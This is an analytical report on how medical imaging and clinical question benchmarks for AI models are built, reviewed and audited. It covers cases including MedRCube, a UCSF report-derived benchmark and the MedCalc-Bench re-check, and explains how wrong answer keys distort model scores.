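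The other guideline is *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). Two of its 40 items, listed in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, add reporting requirements that are important for benchmarks. Authors should state whether the people who set the reference standard had access to clinical information and to the results of the test under study, and explain how they handled indeterminate results. For a benchmark, this means disclosing whether reviewers saw a model's answer and what happened to items without a clear key.

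Neither guideline requires a particular panel, so a paper can comply fully and still rely on one reader. A few years ago, few studies even reported how they set their reference standard. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* checked 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging against the first version of CLAIM. Only 25% defined their reference standard or used a common definition, and 3% explained why they had chosen it, although half used strong evidence such as pathology or follow-up. The guidance has weaknesses too. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, rated 16 guidance documents and recommended four without changes, including CLAIM. The 16 documents scored lowest on how rigorously they were developed.

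RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark shows why the exact rule for agreement matters. According to the project's website, RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* (2026), the set has "at least three independent confirmations per study". In the paper, three radiologists reviewed each image, but two "Agree All" votes were enough for inclusion. A user who read only the website would think that all the reviewers had agreed on every answer key.

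### What reviewers caught during construction

Reviewers of *MedXpertQA*, a set of difficult examination questions, caught many faults that language models had introduced. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) had used language models to write extra distractors and to reword questions from medical examinations, so that other models would be less likely to recognise the questions from training. Licensed physicians reviewed every question, 2,578 with text only and 2,105 with images, and found the following faults.

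| Fault | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable options | 399 | None listed |
| Unreasonable options | 15 | None listed |
| Badly formatted options | 21 | None listed |
| Inconsistent information | 73 | 217 |
| Inconsistent narrative | 5 | 70 |
| Badly formatted question | 15 | 100 |
| Source of the question left in the text | None listed | 53 |

Inapplicable options affected about 15% of the text questions, probably because Zuo and colleagues expanded these questions to ten options each, so the models had to generate many distractors. Image questions have only five options, which often depend on the image, and most of these questions could not be expanded. Their most common fault was inconsistent information, which affected about 10%. This category probably covers new wording that lost key facts or added wrong ones, since reviewers were instructed to check for both.

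The physicians corrected most of the faulty questions and deleted 223, but they did not catch every flaw. One example in the paper asks which of a patient's current drugs caused his symptoms, and four of the ten options are drugs he does not take. A careful reader can rule those out, which improves the odds of guessing correctly from one in ten to one in six.

Most questions in the set began as professional examination items, so the counts mainly measure problems introduced by rewriting. They are weak evidence of how often reviewers would find a wrong answer key in a set that software had built from image labels.

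MedPRMBench had a larger panel, of 86 physicians from major Chinese hospitals. They reviewed 14,982 candidate questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a version with planted errors. A second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6% of the review records. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on data with and without the physicians' review. Training on the reviewed data raised the share of errors the model found by 6.55 percentage points and cut its false alarms on correct chains from 5.6% to 2.1%. Part of that gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions, because the test labels had gone through the same review.

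In the last step of that process, Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they excluded the 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this test. This probably removed some careless corrections, but it may also have removed cases in which the physician was right and the models were wrong, which are some of the most useful for testing models.

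### Templates, samples and whole sets

In the survey by Mishra and colleagues, 51.1% of clinicians preferred question sets curated by hand. Builders of large automatic sets have to decide how much clinicians will review, and "reviewed by radiologists" can describe three very different checks.

Reviewing templates takes the least time. If software fills the names of findings into 30 question patterns, a radiologist can read all 30 in an hour or two. Correcting a mismatch in a template, like the BI-RADS one MedBenchAgent reports, would fix every item made from it. But a template has no image, so this check can't reveal a wrong label or a second finding.

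Checking a random sample of finished items can show how common such faults are. Zuo and colleagues used a language model to give each question a secondary label, showing whether it tests reasoning or mainly knowledge. Experts checked a random sample of 890 questions and found 39 wrong labels, or 4.4%. At that rate, about 155 of the remaining 3,560 questions would also be mislabelled.

Small samples can miss a fault entirely. Bao and colleagues checked 50 items for MedRCube. If 1% of items have a particular fault, a random sample of that size has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Builders can also sample more heavily where they expect trouble, for example among labels for pneumothorax or airspace opacity, as long as they do not report the result as the fault rate of the whole set.

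Only a review of every item with its image can remove individual wrong answer keys. RSNA's panel needed 3,000 readings to produce a benchmark of 200 images. At the same three readings per item, MedRCube's 7,626 items would need almost 23,000. A large set would need fewer readings if reviewers checked all the templates, one radiologist checked every image against its label, and others read an image only where that radiologist disagreed with the label or was unsure. However, a wrong label that the radiologist accepted would get no further check.

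### When reviewers see the proposed key

Reviewers who see a proposed answer first may be drawn towards it, an effect called anchoring. RSNA's radiologists saw suggested labels first. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy should not suffer, since three radiologists still verify each image, and that the suggestions save time and help readers notice findings they might miss. The radiologists did not approve everything, as the majority withheld "Agree All" for 61.9% of the images. But no comparison group labelled the same images without suggestions, so the study can't show how many wrong labels the radiologists accepted because of them.

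Reviewers who see the key can also miss a second correct option. If a radiograph shows both a pneumothorax and an effusion, and both are options, every reviewer may accept "pneumothorax" as the key because it is true. If they answered without seeing the key, some would choose the effusion, revealing that the item has two correct answers.

A better procedure is to have reviewers answer the item before they see the key. Their initial answers provide evidence for the key, and their later comments help the builder repair the item. This takes longer, but a builder can test whether the extra time is worthwhile by randomly assigning some items to each procedure and comparing how many faults the reviewers report. The same kind of comparison would show whether a second checker who sees a colleague's work, as in MedPRMBench, misses more faults than one who starts afresh.

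### Items on which experts split

Most builders drop disputed items. RSNA's panel approved 381 of its 1,000 images, and Wei and colleagues chose the final 200 from those. They note that difficult images are valuable because they expose the limits of models, but their rule removes many of them. It also removes some clear images. If all three radiologists noticed that the software had missed an obvious effusion, they would all withhold "Agree All", and the image would be dropped even though they agreed on what it shows. The final set therefore favours images whose labels the software had already extracted correctly from the report.

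What happens to an item should depend on why its readers disagreed. If two radiologists chose different options because "lung opacity" and "consolidation" both fit, the builder can remove one of those options. If the lead-in is unclear, rewriting it may be enough. New readers should then answer the revised item, since the first readers already know what the dispute was about.

Some disagreements remain because the image supports two readings. Dropping every such question would make the benchmark easier than clinical work, where radiologists meet these images regularly, and would raise the scores of models that do badly on them. Keeping the questions but accepting only one answer would penalise models for giving an answer that a competent radiologist also gave. A builder can accept both answers, but in a four-option question this raises the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 50%. A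 builder can also give partial credit according to how many experts chose each option. If three of five radiologists chose consolidation and two chose atelectasis, those answers would earn 0.6 and 0.4. This keeps more information, but with only five readers the weights are imprecise, and one changed vote could reverse them.

In the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, test-takers state their confidence and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero, while a confident wrong answer loses points. The Decoder reports that under these rules the radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. Reviewers of benchmark items could also be allowed to answer "I don't know". If three radiologists all gave that answer, they would be agreeing that the image isn't enough to answer the question, whereas a forced choice would record their guesses as a disagreement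 or, by luck, as a majority.

Users need to see the votes, whichever rule a builder adopts. Wei and colleagues publish whether two or all three radiologists chose "Agree All" for each image, so anyone can calculate a model's score on only the unanimous images. If two models swap ranks when the disputed images are left out, their original order depends on answer keys that one of the three radiologists did not fully accept.

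## How MedRCube and a report-based benchmark were built and checked

Bao and colleagues published MedRCube in April 2026, with 7,626 items made from 36 existing image collections. It uses all three controls. Clinicians approved its question templates, its option names came from standard vocabularies, and a language model reviewed the items against rules adapted from the NBME guide. In June, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described another method, which takes the answers from radiologists' written reports. In both projects, clinicians approve patterns and software then applies them to thousands of images, so the quality of each item depends on the automatic steps after approval.

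### From image collections to tasks

The collections behind MedRCube carry different kinds of labels. Some name a disease, while others outline a tumour or an organ. Bao and colleagues used this metadata to decide which questions each image could support, and defined eight tasks at three levels:

- low: the type of scan, the view and the imaging protocol, such as the kind of MRI sequence
- middle: the organ, and the location of a lesion
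- high: the abnormality, the disease and its severity

Each item is also classified by body region and type of scan, so the set forms a grid much like an examiner's blueprint. The grid covers 6,626 items. The other 1,000, which did not fit the grid, come from ROCOv2, a collection of captioned images.

A grid shows gaps but does not by itself balance the set. Ten of the 36 collections have names referring to the coronavirus, and together they supply 1,650 items, 22% of the set. Not all of these items ask about COVID-19, but a blueprint based on radiologists' daily work would hardly give these collections so much weight. The collections may also overlap. Two of them, which supply 127 items on pneumothorax and related tasks, cite the same original source, so one mislabelled radiograph could affect several items.

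CT and MRI scans consist of many slices, but MedRCube shows only one. If the source collection outlines the diseased area, software picks the slice where that area is largest. Otherwise it picks the central slice. Using the central slice is risky because the answer key comes from the label of the whole scan, and that slice can miss the disease, such as a small tumour near the top of the lung on a chest CT.

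### One disease item, step by step

The item below is invented, but each step follows the method Bao and colleagues describe. It starts with a chest CT from a patient with COVID-19.

| Step | What happens to the item | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The scan has the label "COVID-19" and an outline of the diseased lung | The collection's original annotators |
| Task | The disease label allows a diagnosis question | Rules applied to the metadata |
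| Image | Software takes the slice with the largest outlined area and shades that area red | A fixed rule |
| Question | "Which disease does this image most likely show?" | Clinicians approved the pool of templates; software picks one at random |
| Candidate distractors | Flu pneumonia, viral pneumonia, lung abscess, pulmonary embolism | HPO, then a language model |
| Filter | "Viral pneumonia" goes, because it is a broader term that includes COVID-19 pneumonia | The automatic pipeline |
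| Standard names | "Flu pneumonia" becomes "Influenza pneumonia" | A vocabulary supplies 20 candidates; a language model chooses |
| Review | The text passes or fails each of seven rules | A language model |

The finished item might look like this:

> The image is one slice of a chest CT scan. Which disease does this image most likely show?
>
> A. Influenza pneumonia
>
> B. COVID-19
>
> C. Lung abscess
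>
> D. Pulmonary embolism

After the original labelling, the only clinicians involved are those who approved the template, and they approved it without seeing this scan or these options. HPO and the disease vocabulary influence which distractors appear and what they are called. Language models make most of the remaining decisions.

All four options are lung diseases, none is a subtype of another, and the wording is clear. But influenza and COVID-19 can each cause hazy patches in both lungs, and doctors usually tell them apart with a laboratory test. The answer key may therefore be correct for the patient even though a radiologist who saw only this slice could defend option A.

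### Three ways of making options

MedRCube makes the disease answer options as in the example. Software first searches HPO for diseases with similar abnormalities. A language model then generates two groups of distractors, "similar" and "normal". The similar ones make the item hard, and the normal ones moderate its difficulty. After filtering, software samples from both groups.

The prompt for similar distractors specifies diseases with similar symptoms or pathophysiology (how a disease disrupts the body), but such diseases can look different on a scan. Asthma and heart failure both cause breathlessness, but the chest radiograph is often normal in asthma and shows an enlarged heart or fluid in heart failure. Choosing distractors by symptoms can therefore produce some that are too easy to rule out and others, like influenza in the example, that may be impossible to rule out from the image.

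The published prompts leave two details unclear. The prompt for similar diseases has slots for the correct diagnosis and the number of distractors but none for the diseases found in HPO, so it is unclear how much HPO shapes the final options. The prompt for normal distractors specifies diseases of the same body region, but the note beside it describes their purpose as a comparison with diseases of other regions. For a chest CT, following the prompt would give options such as lung abscess, while following the note could give kidney stones, which anyone who recognises a chest could rule out.

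Questions about abnormalities use a different prompt. It gives the language model the name of the finding, the type of scan and the body region, and asks for other findings that could be mistaken for it or that often occur in that region. The prompt does not list the image's other findings, so the model could offer one of them as a distractor. The filters would miss this error because they check for overlapping terms, not for a second correct answer.

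In ChestX-ray14, which supplies 324 of MedRCube's items, 20,795 of the 112,120 radiographs (19%) have more than one label, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *League of Radiologists*. A builder could discard any distractor that matches one of the image's other labels, but this would miss distractors that match findings the labels omit.

The third method, which is the safest, is for questions with a small, fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. MedRCube takes the options from lists that people have checked for completeness and overlap. For instance, an image plane is normally axial, coronal or sagittal, so the list takes seconds to check and can be used for every question of that type.

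Software then replaces the names in the answer options with standard ones. The main text of the paper lists ICD-11 as the source for disease names, but the appendix lists both ICD-10 and ICD-11. Using both could put differently styled names in the same question. For example, the ICD-10 category "Pneumonia, organism unspecified" would stand out beside plain disease names and might overlap with them.

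MedRCube filters out overlapping options before it standardises their names. If two differently worded distractors then map to the same entry, the item contains a duplicate that the filter could not have detected. The later review can catch the duplicate because it is visible in the text, but repeating the filter after the mapping would take less work and be more reliable.

### What the reviewer judges

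GPT-5.1 reviews each item and marks it pass or fail on seven rules, four about the question and three about the options. To test the model, Bao and colleagues had a doctoral candidate in clinical medicine apply the same rules to 50 randomly chosen items and compared the two sets of verdicts.

| Rule | Agreement | Items in dispute | Can text alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms are accurate | 98% | 1 | Yes |
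| The question is logically consistent | 98% | 1 | Yes |
| The wording is unambiguous | 94% | 3 | Mostly |
| The question needs an image and has a factual answer | 98% | 1 | Partly |
| Options are of the same kind | 94% | 3 | Yes |
| Options do not overlap | 96% | 2 | Mostly |
| Distractors are plausible and the key is clearly best | 96% | 2 | No |
| All seven verdicts match | 84% | 8 | |

Agreement was 90% on the three option rules combined, lower than on any other rule or group of rules. Bao and colleagues conclude that the model's review closely matches expert judgement and is reliable enough for large-scale quality control.

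The sample is small for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 92% for full agreement (42 of 50 items) and about 79% to 96% for the 90% figure. If the first interval holds for all 7,626 items, the candidate and the model would disagree about something in roughly 640 to 2,170 of them. A disagreement does not necessarily mean the item is faulty, since either reviewer may be wrong.

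A larger problem is that Bao and colleagues report neither pass rates nor kappa. GPT-5.1 and the candidate each applied seven rules to 50 items, and their verdicts differed in 13 of 350 pairs. The same figures would result if GPT-5.1 had passed every item on every rule and missed 13 faults that the candidate found. Kappa for passing or failing an item would then be 0. The same figures could also result if both had rejected many of the same items. For example, if both failed the same ten items for the same reasons and each failed four that the other passed, they would still agree fully on 84% of items, but kappa would be about 0.60.

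Other tests of automatic reviewers have had this problem. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, reviewed 14 studies, including a test of SAQUET, a program that checks questions against 19 writing rules. SAQUET agreed with human experts on 94.13% of 5,149 verdicts, but a program that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 93.09%, because the experts had found a flaw in only 356 cases. SAQUET matched the experts on all 19 rules for just 38% of the questions.

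Some flaws were especially hard to find. Moore and Diana list SAQUET's F1 score for each rule. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed flaws and false alarms. For detecting questions with more than one correct answer, it ranged from 0 to 0.46 across five subjects. In a study of dental questions by Wu and colleagues, which the review also covers, GPT-4 found 12 of 44 flaws that experts had identified, and only one of the six wrong or missing answers. Newer models probably do better. But a wrong answer key and a second correct answer damage an imaging question most, and these older results are a reason to measure how well each is detected instead of averaging over all rules.

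It also matters when Bao and colleagues drew their 50 items. If they drew them from the finished benchmark, after removing items the model had rejected, then the model had passed every item in the sample, and all eight disputes would be items that only the candidate rejected. If they drew the sample before that step, it could include items that both had rejected. A table of how many items each reviewer passed and rejected would settle the question.

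### The claim and the design

Bao and colleagues require that an expert be able to reach "a single definitive answer from the image and question alone", without relying on the options. This requirement applies the cover test to images, and they call it critical.

The reviewing model's prompt contains a weaker rule. The model receives no images and must judge whether the question needs visual information and has an objective answer. The prompt gives "What abnormality is present in the lower right quadrant?" as an example that should pass, but whether that question has one answer depends on the image. If the quadrant shows two abnormalities, or none that a radiologist can see, the question fails the paper's own standard and still passes the review.

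The rule that the key must clearly be the best option has the same weakness, because a model given only the text can't check the key against the image. The doctoral candidate followed the same written rules, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that any key was right for its image.

The accounts of the clinicians' role also differ. In the paper, medical experts vetted the question templates and a language model reviewed the items, but in the description that Bao and colleagues published with their code, clinicians reviewed "all question templates and final items". The paper's version is more detailed and fits the agreement study better, since there would be little need to show that a model can stand in for an expert if experts had already checked everything. MedRCube may therefore be unsuitable for users who need answer keys that clinicians have confirmed.

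Bao and colleagues acknowledge that errors from the original annotations may remain, but they do not estimate how many answer keys are wrong. Outsiders could estimate this by having radiologists check a sample, but roughly 1,000 items come without their images because the original licences forbid redistribution. To check those items, they would first need to get access from the original providers.

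### Answers from radiology reports

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) at UCSF drew their questions from private hospital reports rather than public labels, so the questions should not already be in any model's training data. They first described the method in June, in *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* gave a fuller account in September. That version has 33,870 questions on 2,509 cases, all cancer patients, in four groups: CT of the liver, MRI of the liver, CT of the lungs and MRI of the brain.

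The pipeline makes two kinds of question. A liver scan report might read, "2.3 cm lesion in segment 7 with washout. No portal vein thrombus." Washout means the lesion loses injected contrast dye faster than the surrounding liver, which is a sign of cancer.

For the 14,449 questions of the first kind, software turns the report into a standard form. One field might be "washout", with the values yes and no, and another might be the lesion's segment. A language model drafts the list of fields from a sample of reports, guided by reporting systems such as LI-RADS for the liver and Lung-RADS for the lungs. Clinicians then check that each field describes something visible on the image. Fixed rules convert each completed field into a question. A yes-or-no field becomes a yes-or-no question, while a field with more values gets three to five options, and the wrong options are values from the rest of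 the dataset.

Because every option is a value of the same field, the options are automatically of one kind, and clinicians can look for overlaps when they approve the field. This is a clear advantage over asking a language model for distractors. However, the questions are less varied. About 92% of the brain questions of this kind are yes-or-no, so a guesser gets half of them right on average, and often more if one answer is much more common.

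The two accounts differ on how the form is filled in. In June, Liu and colleagues wrote that a language model extracts the values from each report. In September, Liu and colleagues described fixed rules, with few calls to a language model. Rules are easier to check because they repeat the same mistake every time, so a reviewer who finds one error can trace the rest. But rules also have to handle findings that a report omits. If a radiologist does not mention washout, the lesion may have none, or the radiologist may not have thought it worth recording. Treating every omission as "no" would make some answer keys wrong.

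A language model writes the other 19,421 questions directly from the reports' findings and conclusions. For the example, a question might be "How large is the lesion?", with "2.3 cm" as the key. An automatic check then discards any question whose key the report does not explicitly support. Like MedRCube's review, this check compares text with text, but its evidence is better because the report describes the patient whose scan is in the question.

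A question that the report supports may still be unanswerable from the image, because radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones. For example, a question about whether a tumour has grown since the last visit would pass the report check even though the model receives no earlier scan. Fytas and colleagues found the same kind of problem in chest radiographs. Clinicians at UCSF reviewed the fields and question templates but not the individual questions, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

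The images may also be insufficient. MedRCube shows one slice, while the UCSF benchmark samples 144 slices from each scan and tiles them into a single picture as a 12-by-12 grid. This avoids missing the lesion by choosing the wrong slice, but it leaves each slice at most about 128 by 128 pixels. On questions about the size of liver lesions on CT, the five models in the September study averaged 29.5%, nine percentage points above chance.

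Liu and colleagues argue that small slices do not fully explain the poor results, since the models did well on other questions about the same pictures, such as whether a finding is present. That argument holds for findings that are easy to see, but a 2.3 cm lesion is only a few pixels wide in slices that small, so the difference between two size options may be one or two pixels. If radiologists also failed using the tiled pictures, the problem would be the question rather than the model.

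### When the questions change

Comparing the two UCSF versions is a rare way to see how much the generated questions affect a score. Both include 480 brain MRI cases with images from the same public collection, but the number of report-derived brain questions fell from 7,656 to 2,552. The mix of questions with different numbers of answer options also changed, which raised the score expected from guessing.

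| Model | June, accuracy | September, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| MedGemma1.0-27B | 61.3% | 46.6% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 29.7% |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the larger MedGemma model, which Google adapted for medicine, grew from about 7 points to 34. The most likely cause is the new set of questions. Easier guessing can't explain the change, because it would have raised every model's score. The models may have received the images differently, but this is less likely, since the same five models' scores on the liver and lung questions moved by at most 2.3 points. Anyone choosing a model for brain MRI from the June results would have thought these two models nearly equal.

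The confidence intervals did not reflect this. They were about two points either way for these scores because they account for sampling different patients but not for rerunning the question generator. Benchmark builders who generate questions automatically could produce several sets from the same cases and report how much the scores vary between them.

Hospitals that adopt the pipeline would have to deal with this variation themselves. Liu and colleagues released the software so any institution can build a benchmark from its own scans and reports. The questions then stay private, so outsiders can't check the answer keys. Two hospitals would also have different questions, so a model's scores could differ between them even if it read their scans equally well.

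### Item generators for radiology teaching

Radiology teachers were generating questions from templates before vision-language models existed. *Automated Test-Item Generation System for Retrieval Practice in Radiology Education* (Gunabushanam, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) described Radmatic, a program that produces many questions from one "item-model" written by a teacher. It produces true-or-false questions about knowledge and questions about images. Two faculty members with no programming experience wrote item-models with it.

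Of the 54 radiology residents at the institution, 25 took part in the study and 12 used the questions regularly. Participants rated the questions 7.9 out of 10 on average. This suggests that residents liked practising with them, but it doesn't show that the answer keys were correct or that the questions measured skill. Faults matter less in a teaching tool than in a benchmark, because a resident can ask a colleague about a strange question. In *Ontology-Based Multiple Choice Question Generation*, Al-Yahya (2014) tested a system that builds questions from ontologies and found its questions satisfactory only to a certain extent, with weaknesses in their language and educational value.

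In a later study, *Artificial intelligence in radiology examinations* (2025), 115 medical students in Türkiye answered five questions written by a radiologist, five by ChatGPT-4o and five generated from templates. On average, they got 2.9 of the radiologist's questions right and 2.3 in each of the other two sets. All five template questions separated strong students from weak ones adequately, compared with four of the radiologist's and three of ChatGPT's. With so few questions per method, those differences could easily be due to chance.

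The templates in that study also show how a rule can build a clue into every question. They covered five joint diseases and gave each one a fixed age range and sex:

| Disease | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ankylosing spondylitis | 22–45 | Male |
| Psoriatic arthritis | 30–58 | Either |
| Gout | 35–65 | Male |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 40–80 | Female |
| Osteoarthritis | 55–85 | Either |

Under these rules, a man of 25 can only have ankylosing spondylitis, and a woman of 32 can only have psoriatic arthritis. A model could learn or infer this pattern and name the disease without looking at the radiograph. The ranges are medically reasonable and using them may be good clinical reasoning, but the benchmark is meant to test image reading. Two faculty members approved the five questions in the examination, but such a clue is much easier to spot in the table of rules than in any single question.

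Kim and colleagues put more effort into the labels. They built a teaching game from three public collections of chest radiographs, cutting 493,785 images to 881, from which software generated 2,305 questions. They left out pneumonia because readers often disagree about it and the diagnosis needs clinical information. They also kept only images with a single labelled finding, which removes most questions with a second correct answer if the labels are complete.

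Of the 881 images, 603 came from subsets that radiologists had labelled. For the rest, Kim and colleagues started with 91,325 images from ChestX-ray14 and kept 542 on which the original label and three image classifiers agreed with high confidence. They then checked heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the classifiers and dropped 264 of the 542 images, almost half, because the maps highlighted the wrong area, suggesting that the classifiers had reached the expected answer for the wrong reason.

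This selection suits beginners, who need clear examples, but it would suit a benchmark less well because it keeps the images that are already easy for existing software. The classifiers are also not an independent check on the labels, because they use the CheXNet design, which its developers trained on ChestX-ray14 itself. They may have learned some of the collection's labelling errors, in which case their predictions would match the wrong labels.

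## Re-checks of published benchmarks

Benchmark builders check their questions before release and choose what to check. After release, outsiders can test whether the answer key is correct. The most detailed recent audit of this kind covers a benchmark of text questions, but image questions can have the same faults, and errors in the answer key affect scores in the same way.

### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

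MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as CURB-65, which measures the severity of pneumonia. It covers 55 scores, with 1,047 test items and 10,053 training items. Its builders used GPT-3.5 to match notes to scores and GPT-4 to extract the necessary values from each note. A short program for each score then calculated the answer. The builders also reviewed the test items by hand.

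Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-checked the test items in three phases:

1. **Automated audit.** Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each stored answer, along with the values that GPT-4 had extracted and the formula. It did this five times per item, and an answer counted as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 items (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 scores.
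2. **Blind recomputation.** The same model calculated each answer again from only the note and the question. It could search the web, run code, or reply that the note did not support an answer. A new answer generally needed four matching runs out of five, and 887 items reached that standard.
3. **Physician review.** Three physicians, all co-authors of the study, recalculated 50 disputed items without seeing either answer.

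In the second phase, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 items, and the model classified the score as not computable on another 66. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set, so Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or not computable. On the 50 items in the third phase, the new answers matched the physician's on 37 (74%), and the original answers matched on 10 (20%).

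Ye and colleagues ranked the items by how far the two answers differed and drew the 50 from that ranking. At least one answer to each of these items had to be wrong or imprecise, so the 20% doesn't describe the whole test set. Only one physician read each item, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

The figure of "at least 27%" is also less certain than it sounds, because it counts disagreements between two sets of AI-generated answers. If physicians rejected the original answer on 80% of all 286 disputed items, as they did in the sample, about 229 answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. Errors among the other 761 items would raise that figure. A separate clinician review by Benlu Wang and others, which Ye and colleagues cite, recommended removing only 10.3% of the test items.

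The second phase also used a stricter standard than the comparison with physicians. It counted a score of 2 against a score of 3 as a likely error because they differ by more than 5%, whereas the comparison with physicians allowed a one-point difference between whole-number scores below 20. The stricter standard is relevant for a benchmark that marks models by the 5% rule, but the 27% therefore includes some one-point differences.

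### Where the wrong answers came from

Ye and colleagues found three recurring kinds of error, and imaging benchmarks have close equivalents of each.

| Error | Example in MedCalc-Bench | Imaging equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value extracted | GPT-4 took a haemoglobin result for albumin, a blood protein | Software turns "no pneumothorax" into a pneumothorax label |
| Wrong rule | A program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one value twice | A template asks for a BI-RADS category but offers types of finding |
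| Unanswerable question | A correction for high blood sugar, applied to a patient with dangerously low blood sugar | A question asks whether a tumour has grown, without an earlier scan |

In the albumin error, a plausible calculation produced an absurd answer. The question asked for the anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for albumin. The gap is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, here 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The usual correction adds 2.5 for each gram per decilitre of albumin below 4. GPT-4 entered the haemoglobin value of 17.1 as albumin, which gave 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. No patient has an albumin of 17.1, and this patient's note did not give an albumin value. Checking that each value was physically possible would have caught the mistake.

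Some disputed items had no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of illness, but the question does not specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Answers can also change with guidelines. The morphine equivalent of 100 mg of methadone a day is 1,200 mg under older American guidance, which used a factor of 12, and 470 mg under current guidance, which uses 4.7. Fixing such items requires naming the date or the guideline in the question, because correcting the answer key would leave the question ambiguous.

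### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 1 − *e*. In MedCalc-Bench, the new answers matched the original ones on 601 of the 887 recomputed items, so a model that always gave the new answer would score about 68% against the original answer key.

Four leading models had already reached that ceiling when Ye and colleagues tested them in February 2026. They scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised labels. Many of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore errors in the answer key.

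The size of that gain is uncertain, because Gemini produced most of the revised labels and the tested models may make some of the same mistakes. The 887 items also exclude those on which Gemini's five runs did not agree, and the excluded items are probably harder than average.

The gain varied by about 7 points between models, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst original scores. Wrong keys therefore did not cost every model the same amount. The general formula shows how this can change a ranking:

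score = (1 − *e*)*c* + *em*

Here *c* is the model's accuracy on correctly keyed items, and *m* is how often its answer matches the wrong key on miskeyed items. Suppose a chest X-ray benchmark has 1,000 four-option items, and software assigned the wrong key to 100 of them. Model A was not trained on that software's labels, while Model B was and has learned many of the same mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
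|---|---|---|
| True answers on the 900 correctly keyed items | 810 | 765 |
| True answers on the 100 miskeyed items | 90 | 15 |
| **True accuracy** | **90.0%** | **78.0%** |
| Answers that match the wrong key | 3 | 80 |
| **Benchmark score** | **81.3%** | **84.5%** |

Model A is 12 points better at reading the images but scores 3.2 points lower. Random errors would only have narrowed its lead.

Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that matched the label. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 items with the same settings, but one used the original labels and the other used the recomputed ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 physician-labelled items. By the last part of training, the copy with recomputed labels averaged 51.9% and the copy with original labels averaged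 38.4%.

The 13.5-point difference is larger than a developer should expect elsewhere, because it was measured on 50 items where the two sets of labels disagreed. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 test items, marked against the new labels, and about one point on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. The published margin of error for the 13.5 points, roughly 3 points either way, seems to reflect variation between training checkpoints. Using only 50 items adds much more uncertainty than that.

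### Text questions that need a missing image

MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, has been scrutinized more than most medical benchmarks. In 2024, while developing the Med-Gemini models, Google had clinicians relabel the MedQA test questions, partly to find those with missing information or wrong answer keys.

Such questions were still in use two years later. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 30 text benchmarks and had a practising physician review samples from four of them. One MedQA question describes a woman who is embarrassed about her nails and refers to a photograph missing from the benchmark. Another depends on a missing electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and a third on a missing summary of a study. These questions still have a stored answer, so a model can earn a mark by guessing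 what the missing material probably showed.

The physician found other faults in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance examinations. One question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, but its options are "A", "B", "C" and "D", presumably because they referred to a diagram. Another asks for the concentration of an eye drug without giving units. Warner and colleagues report examples but no error rate, so their review doesn't show how common these faults are.

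Some of the physician's objections are debatable. One question in CareQA, a Spanish healthcare examination set, describes a diabetic patient with a fever and an infected mass near the anus. The physician objected that the patient needs both antibiotics and surgical drainage, but the options list them separately. Under the examiners' one-best-answer rule, drainage could still be an acceptable answer if it is clearly better than the alternatives. Auditors therefore need to state whether they require a complete answer or only the best available one, because this changes the error rate.

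Scoring software can also mark a correct answer as wrong. Warner and colleagues noticed this in early tests, when models gave the right answer in an unexpected format. Their revised software accepts the option's letter, its text or both. An auditor can rule out this kind of error by reading a model's full answer before concluding that the answer key is wrong.

### How a filter for hard questions collects bad ones

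Benchmark builders often reuse older question sets and keep only the questions that models tend to get wrong. *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws on eight medical text sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and keeps questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. The final benchmark has 862 questions. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA set and 32.2% on the hard questions from it.

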